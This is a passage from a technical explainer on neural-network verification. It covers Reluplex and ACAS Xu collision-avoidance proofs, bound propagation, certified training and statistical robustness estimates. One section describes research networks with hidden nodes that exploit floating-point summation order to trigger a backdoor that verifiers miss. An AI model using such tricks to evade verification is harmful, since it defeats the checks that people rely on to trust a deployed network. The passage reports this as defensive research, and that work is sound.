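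Several of the constructed inputs use overlapping map sections or settings that the real system would not have, so they do not predict running times in normal driving. The slowest input that Takano found with the normal settings and restrictions took 65.8 milliseconds in Rust and 193.0 in C++. But the replay alone would not have shown how slow the program can get if those restrictions fail.

The limit on comparisons does not limit the running time. The longest Rust run came from an input with about 9% fewer comparisons than the maximum, because searching the map for nearby elements also takes time. Takano's limit on that search is 25.9 billion steps, about 2,000 times as many as any of the ten inputs needed, so multiplying it by a time per step would give a bound too loose to be useful. The time per step also depends on the cache and the operating system. Takano therefore claims no WCET,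 but suggests that the limits on work could lead to one on a predictable processor, where an analysis can bound the time of each operation.

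## Proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Static analysis can bound a neural network's outputs over a range of inputs, much as aiT bounds a program's running time. One of the most popular test cases is a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder).

The designers of ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for current aircraft computers. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks did as well as the table in simulations.

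The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn required), a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and about 13,000 weights and biases.

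### A property as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, in which case the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The inputs are all those that satisfy

1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet

−0.06 ≤ direction of the intruder ≤ 0.06 radians

relative heading ≥ 3.10 radians

own speed ≥ 980 feet per second

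intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second.

A direction of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees off the nose, and a relative heading of π (about 3.14) means that the aircraft fly in exactly opposite directions. For all these inputs, the outputs must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

The network then always advises a turn, although the property leaves open which one.

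### How Reluplex searches

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, meaning an input within the limits whose output breaks the property. If it covers every case without finding one, the property is true. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. The weighted sums in a network are linear but the ReLUs are not, so Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It lets these variables temporarily violate the ReLU function and corrects them during the search.

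Reluplex can check whether the toy network from earlier, with output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), gives an output between 0.5 and 1 for some x between 0 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which requires the first ReLU to have an "after" value of 0.5. That ReLU's "before" value is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too, which also sets x to 0.5. The second ReLU now has a "before" value of −0.5 and an "after" value of 0, which is correct. The search ends with x = 0.5, without having to split into separate cases for whether each ReLU is on or off.

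If Reluplex has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. Once a ReLU's input can only be positive, that ReLU is on and needs no split. Often, after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, these ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off. Checking the third property took about 1,240 splits per network, compared with the 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible on-off combinations of 300 ReLUs.

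| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
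| 5. Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | false | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near, after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

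Reluplex solved eight simpler questions about two of the networks in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three of them with four hours allowed for each.

The two properties were false for different reasons. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score if the previous advisory was a turn. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, so the fault lay in property 2 and not in the networks. Property 8 was false because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

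Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error from time to time and corrects it if it gets too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### What NP-completeness means here

To show that the problem is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues turn logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of this type, known as 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the three values p, q and r becomes

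1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, so with n clauses it reaches n only if all of them are true. A tool that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a way to do that.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the published proof has a slip in the step that rules this out. For each input x and some small number ε, it requires

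ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε.

But the left side is zero for every x in the middle of the range, so the condition excludes nothing. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 instead fixes this. The left side is now the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so only those two values satisfy the condition, and the theorem still holds.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks, so a particular network may be much easier. Solving integer linear programs is NP-hard too, yet aiT does it routinely. In a 2026 contest for verification tools, four tools solved even the 100 networks made from logic puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

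The theorem also concerns exact answers. A safe bound that may be loose takes little more work than running the network.

### Three ways to bound a small network

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, outputs the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation passes plain intervals through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is safe but twice the true maximum. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first ReLU and −1 in the second at the same time. The intervals no longer record that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

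A linear relaxation keeps the connection. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Here, the upper lines are (1 + x)/2 for the first ReLU and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When we add them, x cancels:

y ≤ (1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

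The lower bound depends on the slopes. If both are 1/2, the lower lines cancel as well and give y ≥ 0, the true minimum. If the first slope is 1 and the second is 0, the lines give only y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. A bad choice of slope loosens the bound but doesn't make it unsafe.

The third way is to split on the sign of x, as in the earlier proof about the toy network. In each half, one ReLU is zero and the other is at most 1, so 1 is a safe bound for the whole range.

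In this example, either relaxation or splitting is enough, but often a proof needs both. Take y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), again with x between −1 and 1. The output never exceeds 0.5. The relaxation gives

y ≤ (1 + x)/2 − α(x − 0.5),

and the best slope, α = 0.5, yields an upper bound of 0.75. If the output has to stay below 0.6, this proves nothing. After a split at x = 0, the left half has y = 0 throughout. In the right half the first ReLU is simply x, and with α = 1 the bound is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. One split has completed the proof.

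### From days to seconds

CROWN and its successors apply this recipe to large networks. They start with the output and work backwards, replacing each layer with its lines until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function such as 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Its maximum over a range is easy to find, because x₁ takes its highest value and x₂ its lowest. The current version, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α step by step to tighten the bound. If the bound is still too loose, the program splits the problem, for example into the cases where a certain ReLU is on or off, and uses the added condition in each case to compute a tighter bound. It drops every part it can prove safe. A graphics processor handles many parts at once.

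The program can split either the range of an input or the state of a ReLU. Splitting inputs suits the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition that helps with both kinds of split by cutting away regions already proved safe.

In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. PyRAT is a French tool that uses abstract interpretation, as aiT does. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

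Reluplex took 11 minutes per network on average for property 3. Judging by the order of the results, PyRAT proved it on the same 42 networks in 0.8 to 3.3 seconds each. For property 6, the time fell from 50 hours to about 10 seconds. Newer hardware explains part of the difference. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

The two sets of results seem to differ on one network. Katz and colleagues reported that property 2 was false for 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but the number is 34 in the 2026 results. Several of the newer tools gave the same result for the disputed network, that the property holds, so the mistake was probably in the 2017 result, perhaps because of rounding.

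Verifiers make mistakes. Across the competition's main benchmarks, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or invalid answer. Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to detect, because someone has to find a counterexample or know the right answer in advance. The organisers therefore include some problems with known answers, and in the long run they want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

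Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. On ACAS Xu it correctly classified 115 of the 139 true properties and gave no wrong answers. But its developer acknowledges that its answers are not proofs, and it gave two wrong answers on a set of image-generating networks.

Proofs usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer on the aircraft rounds, so even if a proof is correct, an output very close to the limit could end up on the wrong side of it. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

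### A correct advisory and a safe flight

The third property is worth having, but satisfying it does not keep the aircraft apart. It covers two aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

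Most proofs about neural networks are "open-loop", meaning they cover a single run of the network. A "closed-loop" proof must also cover how the aircraft moves after each advisory, which advisory the network outputs next, and so on until the encounter ends. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes closed-loop verification as often the harder problem.

Bak and Tran (2022) attempted a closed-loop proof for ACAS Xu in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. To make the task as easy as they could for the system, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are much harder, but a system should at least be safe under these.

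The researchers worked backwards from near misses. They divided all possible near misses into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the vertical separation was changing. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see which of those earlier situations would have produced the necessary advisory. They discarded the others and went back another second. If no earlier situation remains, that near miss cannot happen. If the search reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near miss.

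There are infinitely many situations to check, so Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then receives only finitely many different inputs, so they could run it on each one they needed instead of analysing its layers.

The search usually found a near miss in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters without rounding, the original networks also led to near misses. In one case, a faster intruder came from behind. The aircraft had already left the intruder's path, but the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near miss, when the value for the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π radians. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect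 that the jump caused the near miss.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore limited the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and this time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found a near miss with the original networks at 964 feet per second, which is below that range.

The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, not to the original. It also checks for near misses only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks. The near-miss zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

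Random testing would have missed most of this. The developers had evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own ideal conditions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near misses on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, so most batches contained none. The aircraft using the system was not flying faster than 453 feet per second in any of the simulated near misses.

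Averaging simulation results can also hide a failure. Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of near misses with and without it. A system that prevents many near misses and causes a few scores well, even when those few include cases like the intruder from behind, which would have passed safely if the network had done nothing.

Closed-loop proofs have succeeded for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) presents two systems designed as open examples, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, and verifies that both are safe. Bak and Tran report that one analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 hours of processor time, although its networks have half as many ReLUs per layer as those of ACAS Xu and both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. With the same fixed speeds, their own method proved the rounded version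 of the larger ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute.

Engineers could build the rounding into the aircraft, so that the proof would apply to the system that flies. Bak and Tran expect this to make the advice only slightly worse. The network would behave like a large lookup table, which is what it was meant to replace, but would still use far less memory. The method works for a network of any size, provided it has few inputs. A grid with 100 values for each of five inputs has ten billion points, and every further input multiplies that number by 100.

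## Proofs about larger image classifiers and language models

A grid does not work for images because even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Nobody can write down inequalities that describe a picture of a dog either, as they can for an approaching aircraft. Researchers usually settle for a much narrower property called local robustness. They take one photograph that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that the label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most a small amount ε.

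Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, and ε = 1/255 lets each one move up or down by one step. For a 32-by-32 photograph, that allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, which is more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. The proof covers all of them, which no test could do, but they look identical to a person, and the proof does not extend to a second photograph of the same subject.

### What verifiers proved in 2026

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), more than 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network has. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

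| Networks | Parameters | What each proof covers | Proved | False | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight values | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | One sentence and its rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One photograph, ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Robot camera | 0.5–7.4 million | One view, tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
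| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | One photograph, small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | One photograph, small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | One photograph, changes to between one and all 150,528 inputs | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score on VGG-16 is limited evidence because it covers only 18 problems, each about images close to one photograph. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 problems about a family of networks with two inputs, the largest of which has 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Difficulty depends more on how many inputs can change, how far they can change, and which operations the network uses.

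The regions can be very small. The robot-camera proofs cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of about 0.00025 degrees. A working robot moves much further than that between two pictures.

The sentence classifiers come closest to a safety question about chatbots. One of them detects whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small classifier reads. The designers of the problem reworded each sentence in many ways, converted all the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains them. A proof covers every point in the box, but it does not cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. Many points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

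### Why transformers are harder

Current language models are transformers, networks built around a step called attention. For each token, the network gives every token it can look at a relevance score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to take a weighted average. With scores s₁ to sₙ, the share of token i is

exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)].

This formula, the softmax, is difficult for interval arithmetic because the same score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If there are two tokens and each score lies between 0 and 1, the first token's true share is between 0.27 and 0.73. Interval arithmetic puts the numerator between 1 and 2.72 and the denominator between 2 and 5.44, which gives a share between 0.18 and 1.36, although no share can exceed 1. The bounds loosen further when the network multiplies the shares by other values that also depend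 on the input. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves the softmax step exactly for given score ranges, but it does not provide a verifier for a whole language model.

The vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers, and label about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The problem set excludes photographs that a basic method could verify, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs out of 200 understate what it can do. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the set also excludes photographs on which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong or invalid answers on other problems and did not enter the set meant to expose false proofs.

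Research on text has mostly dealt with models that classify it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers only encoders, the type of transformer used for tasks such as deciding whether a review is favourable. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, but it certifies how attention behaves in the first two of the model's twelve layers, not the text the model produces. For changes of up to 0.005 in the first layer, the paper's new method certified 85.4% of 480 cases, compared with 8.5% for intervals and 0.2% for CROWN, which had beaten intervals on smaller models. The 85.4% needs some caution because a search for counterexamples found only 44.8% of the cases stable. A certified case cannot have a counterexample, so either the two figures refer to different properties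 or one of them is wrong.

Memory is another limit. A linear relaxation can need a coefficient for every pair of node and input. For 100,000 nodes and VGG-16's 150,528 inputs, that is 15 billion coefficients, or 60 gigabytes at four bytes each, whereas the graphics processor that α,β-CROWN used in the competition has 24 gigabytes. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split the work across several processors with techniques that developers normally use to train large models. This helps with memory but does not tighten the bounds.

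For large language models, researchers have therefore turned to other guarantees. *Vertex-Softmax* lists filters that check a prompt before the model sees it, statistical guarantees for a distribution of prompts, and monitors that enforce rules on an agent's actions. None of them bounds what the transformer itself computes in the worst case. Even a proof that bounded one run of the network would cover only one token of a reply.

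### Training a network to be provable

Most networks have loose bounds because they weren't trained to have tight ones. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. One network computes 5x − 4x and another computes 0.5x + 0.5x. Both return x, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 5 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second. Certified training steers a network towards weights like those of the second.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. With two classes, a common loss for a photograph of a dog is

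ln[1 + exp(score(cat) − score(dog))].

If the dog scores 2 and the cat 0, the loss is 0.13. In certified training, the computer also passes intervals through the network to bound both scores for every permitted change to the photograph. If the dog's lower bound is 1 and the cat's upper bound is 1.5, the worst-case loss is 0.97. Training reduces this loss by changing the weights until the dog's lower bound is above the cat's upper bound, which proves that no permitted change to this photograph can make the cat score higher than the dog.

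Training on the worst-case loss alone tends to hurt accuracy a lot. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes it with the loss on an altered photograph that an attack has found:

total loss = (1 − w) × loss(attacked photograph) + w × loss(worst-case scores).

If the attacked photograph has a loss of 0.31 and w is 0.1, the total is 0.38. A higher w makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

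Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test photographs that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proves local robustness within 1,000 seconds.

| Photographs and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
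|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports that networks without certified training were already more than 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. So certified training lowers accuracy by at least 10 percentage points at 2/255 and by almost 40 at 8/255. The best certified accuracy the paper cites is 60.5%, probably for 2/255, so five years of work since then have added about six points to that figure.

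The first two rows don't establish whether the standard or the wide network is more robust at 2/255, because the verifier, α,β-CROWN, didn't finish every proof. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on more of its photographs. If both networks were robust on every photograph where that happened, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The unfinished proofs for all six networks used about 35 days of computing.

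Surprisingly, plain intervals often train better networks than tighter relaxations do. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the shape of the loss. Training takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Some tighter relaxations switch the slope of a ReLU's lower line between 0 and 1, depending on the range of its input. A small change in the weights can then make the bound jump, so the step may not lower the loss. Interval bounds are looser but change smoothly enough for these steps to work. Researchers therefore often train with intervals and use a tighter method for the final proof, as with the six networks above.

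### Three points that intervals cannot handle

Mirman and colleagues asked whether enough training could make interval arithmetic sufficient. Their main theorem concerns three points on a line, such as 2, 4 and 6. A network must give a negative number at 2, a positive one at 4 and a negative one at 6, and keep the same sign around each point up to the halfway marks at 3 and 5.

A simple network does this:

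f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(4 − x).

The function 1 − ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(4 − x) equals 1 at x = 4 and falls to zero at 3 and 5. If x can be anything within a distance r of 4, each ReLU lies between 0 and r, so intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 2r. This bound proves that the output is positive when r is below 0.5, but the output is in fact positive for every r below 1.

Other weights may do better, but the theorem shows that for every ReLU network, there is some interval around one of the three points where the property holds but interval arithmetic cannot prove it. The theorem applies only when the regions come arbitrarily close to each other. If a fixed gap separates them, an earlier result shows that some network can have interval bounds as close to the truth as one likes.

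Interval proofs can be impossible for networks with a single hidden layer even when there is a gap between regions of opposite sign. Mirman and colleagues place points with alternating signs 2 apart and require a proof for every input within a distance α of a point. No such network can have interval proofs for all the points if their number is at least 2/α + 5, rounded up. That limit is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1, where the regions around neighbouring points are 1.8 apart.

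They think these results explain the low accuracy of provable networks. The results can explain only part of it, because the theorem concerns plain intervals and verifiers have better methods. For the network above, a linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 1 − r, which proves the property for every r below 1.

### The verified network and the running network

Most proofs leave out the effect of rounding, which depends on the order of the calculation. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. A computer that works out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many inputs they handle at once. The order can even change from run to run.

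Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit rounding to defeat a verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity write that this attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different precision. They also built networks that can fool a verifier even when it uses the same precision as the network.

They started with a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and hid a few extra nodes in it. One of these adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. The result is 512 if the terms are added in that order. If 2⁵³ is added first, all the ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0, which triggers a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. With a simpler backdoor, the network's accuracy on the same graphics processor and software was 0.11% when it was given single images and 98.11% when it was given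 batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them caught the simplest backdoor but missed the one with the 512 ones and one that reacts to the precision of the arithmetic. The 512 ones did not trigger the backdoor in any of the eight environments where the researchers ran the network, but a verifier that is said to cover every possible order should still have found it.

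These attacks require someone to tamper with the network. In an honestly trained network, changing the order of additions normally shifts the outputs very slightly, which matters only if two scores are almost equal. A buyer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier has more reason to worry than a company that verifies its own.

The simplest solution is to keep the order of operations, the precision and the rounding constant on the running system, and have the verifier follow them exactly. The bounds from interval arithmetic then hold for the real outputs too. Airbus did something similar when it made its hardware and software as deterministic as possible, but a graphics processor may run slower this way. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic,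 which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a rounding error that engineers can bound.

Since 2026, the competition's organisers have run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

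### Shorter proofs from understanding a mechanism

General verifiers use a network's weights but have no information about what the weights are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of what networks had learned to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

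They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no ReLUs, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and the network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists, so a computer can check them all. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To cover the list 7, 50, 23, 12, the proof only needs to check lists that end in 12, have 50 as their largest number and contain at most one other number, either 7 or 23. If the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the original list, which mixes them. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

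| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction addresses a problem that also arises with intervals. Suppose the proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f is y, g is −y plus a small term that depends on z, and y lies between 0 and 10. Minimising f and g separately gives about −10, because f is smallest at y = 0 and g is smallest at y = 10. Gross and colleagues first move the average of g over z into f, so the two large terms cancel and only the small one remains. They knew where to do this because the explanation showed which parts of the network barely vary.

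A more accurate explanation also gave better bounds for proofs of the same length. Some of the shortest proofs treat the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of each number, and these proofs gave tighter bounds for networks where this was closer to true. A wrong explanation can produce a weak bound but not a false proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, and cites two later papers that use the method.

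Unlike local robustness proofs, these bounds cover all possible inputs, but they apply to average accuracy, not the worst case. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million lists.

The main obstacle is that a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. If a hundred errors of up to 0.01 each are random, they typically add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. Their network had one layer, and errors can compound further in a network with many.

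Researchers are unlikely to explain large models completely enough to avoid this, and some interpretability researchers now have more practical aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team turned to tasks relevant to AI safety that researchers can test on today's models. A partial explanation can be enough for a monitor that catches some bad behaviour, but a proof has to account for the whole network. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming typical errors instead of the worst possible ones, which would give an estimate rather than a safe bound.

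## Two statistical robustness estimates, CLEVER and randomised smoothing

Two methods from 2018 and 2019 estimate the robustness of large image classifiers by running them many times instead of analysing every layer. CLEVER measures how steeply a network's scores change near a photograph and extrapolates to the steepest slope, much as timing engineers extrapolate to the longest run. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the photograph and picks the most common classification.

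### Dividing the margin by the steepest slope

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 8 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", so the margin is 3. If the margin can never shrink by more than 6 per unit of change to the photograph, the label cannot switch to "cat" before the change reaches 3/6 = 0.5 units. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove the general rule. If L is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere near the photograph, no change smaller than

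[score(dog) − score(cat)] / L

can turn the dog into a cat. The size of a change here is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is a safe bound as long as L is not too low. But L is a maximum over every nearby point, and photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, have 150,528 colour values, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the photograph, calculates the slope of the margin at each, and keeps the steepest. It does this 500 times and fits a reversed Weibull distribution, the extreme value family with an upper limit, to the 500 maxima. That limit is the estimate of L. If the steepest sampled slope is 5.7 and the fitted limit is 6, the score for the dog is 0.5. For Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the calculation took about 74 minutes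 per photograph and target label.

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks, three of them for ImageNet, and compared each score with the smallest change that an attack needed to switch the label. A valid bound has to fit this order:

safe bound ≤ smallest change that works ≤ smallest change an attack has found

For two of the ImageNet networks, the score exceeded the attack's change on at most 4% of photographs. For Inception-v3, it did so on 15 to 25%, depending on the target label, although Weng and colleagues say the excess was fairly small. But when the target was the second most likely label, the average score exceeded the attack's average change for three of the eight smaller networks. For one of these, the score averaged 0.60, while the attack's change averaged only 0.26.

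The reversed Weibull curve fitted the sampled slopes well for nearly every photograph. But as with running times, a good fit is no evidence about cases missing from the sample. In a ReLU network, the slope stays constant while the same ReLUs are on and jumps when that set changes. Weng and colleagues show that, with one hidden layer, the chance of sampling a particular slope equals the share of the sampled volume that has that slope. If the steepest region takes up a billionth of the volume, the chance that any of 512,000 samples lands in it is about 0.05%.

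The samples are also too far from the photograph. In 150,528 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just beneath its surface, so points drawn uniformly within a distance of 5 are practically certain to be more than 4.99 away from the photograph. But the stronger of the two attacks on the ImageNet networks succeeded at average distances of 0.2 to 0.8.

### Goodfellow's staircase

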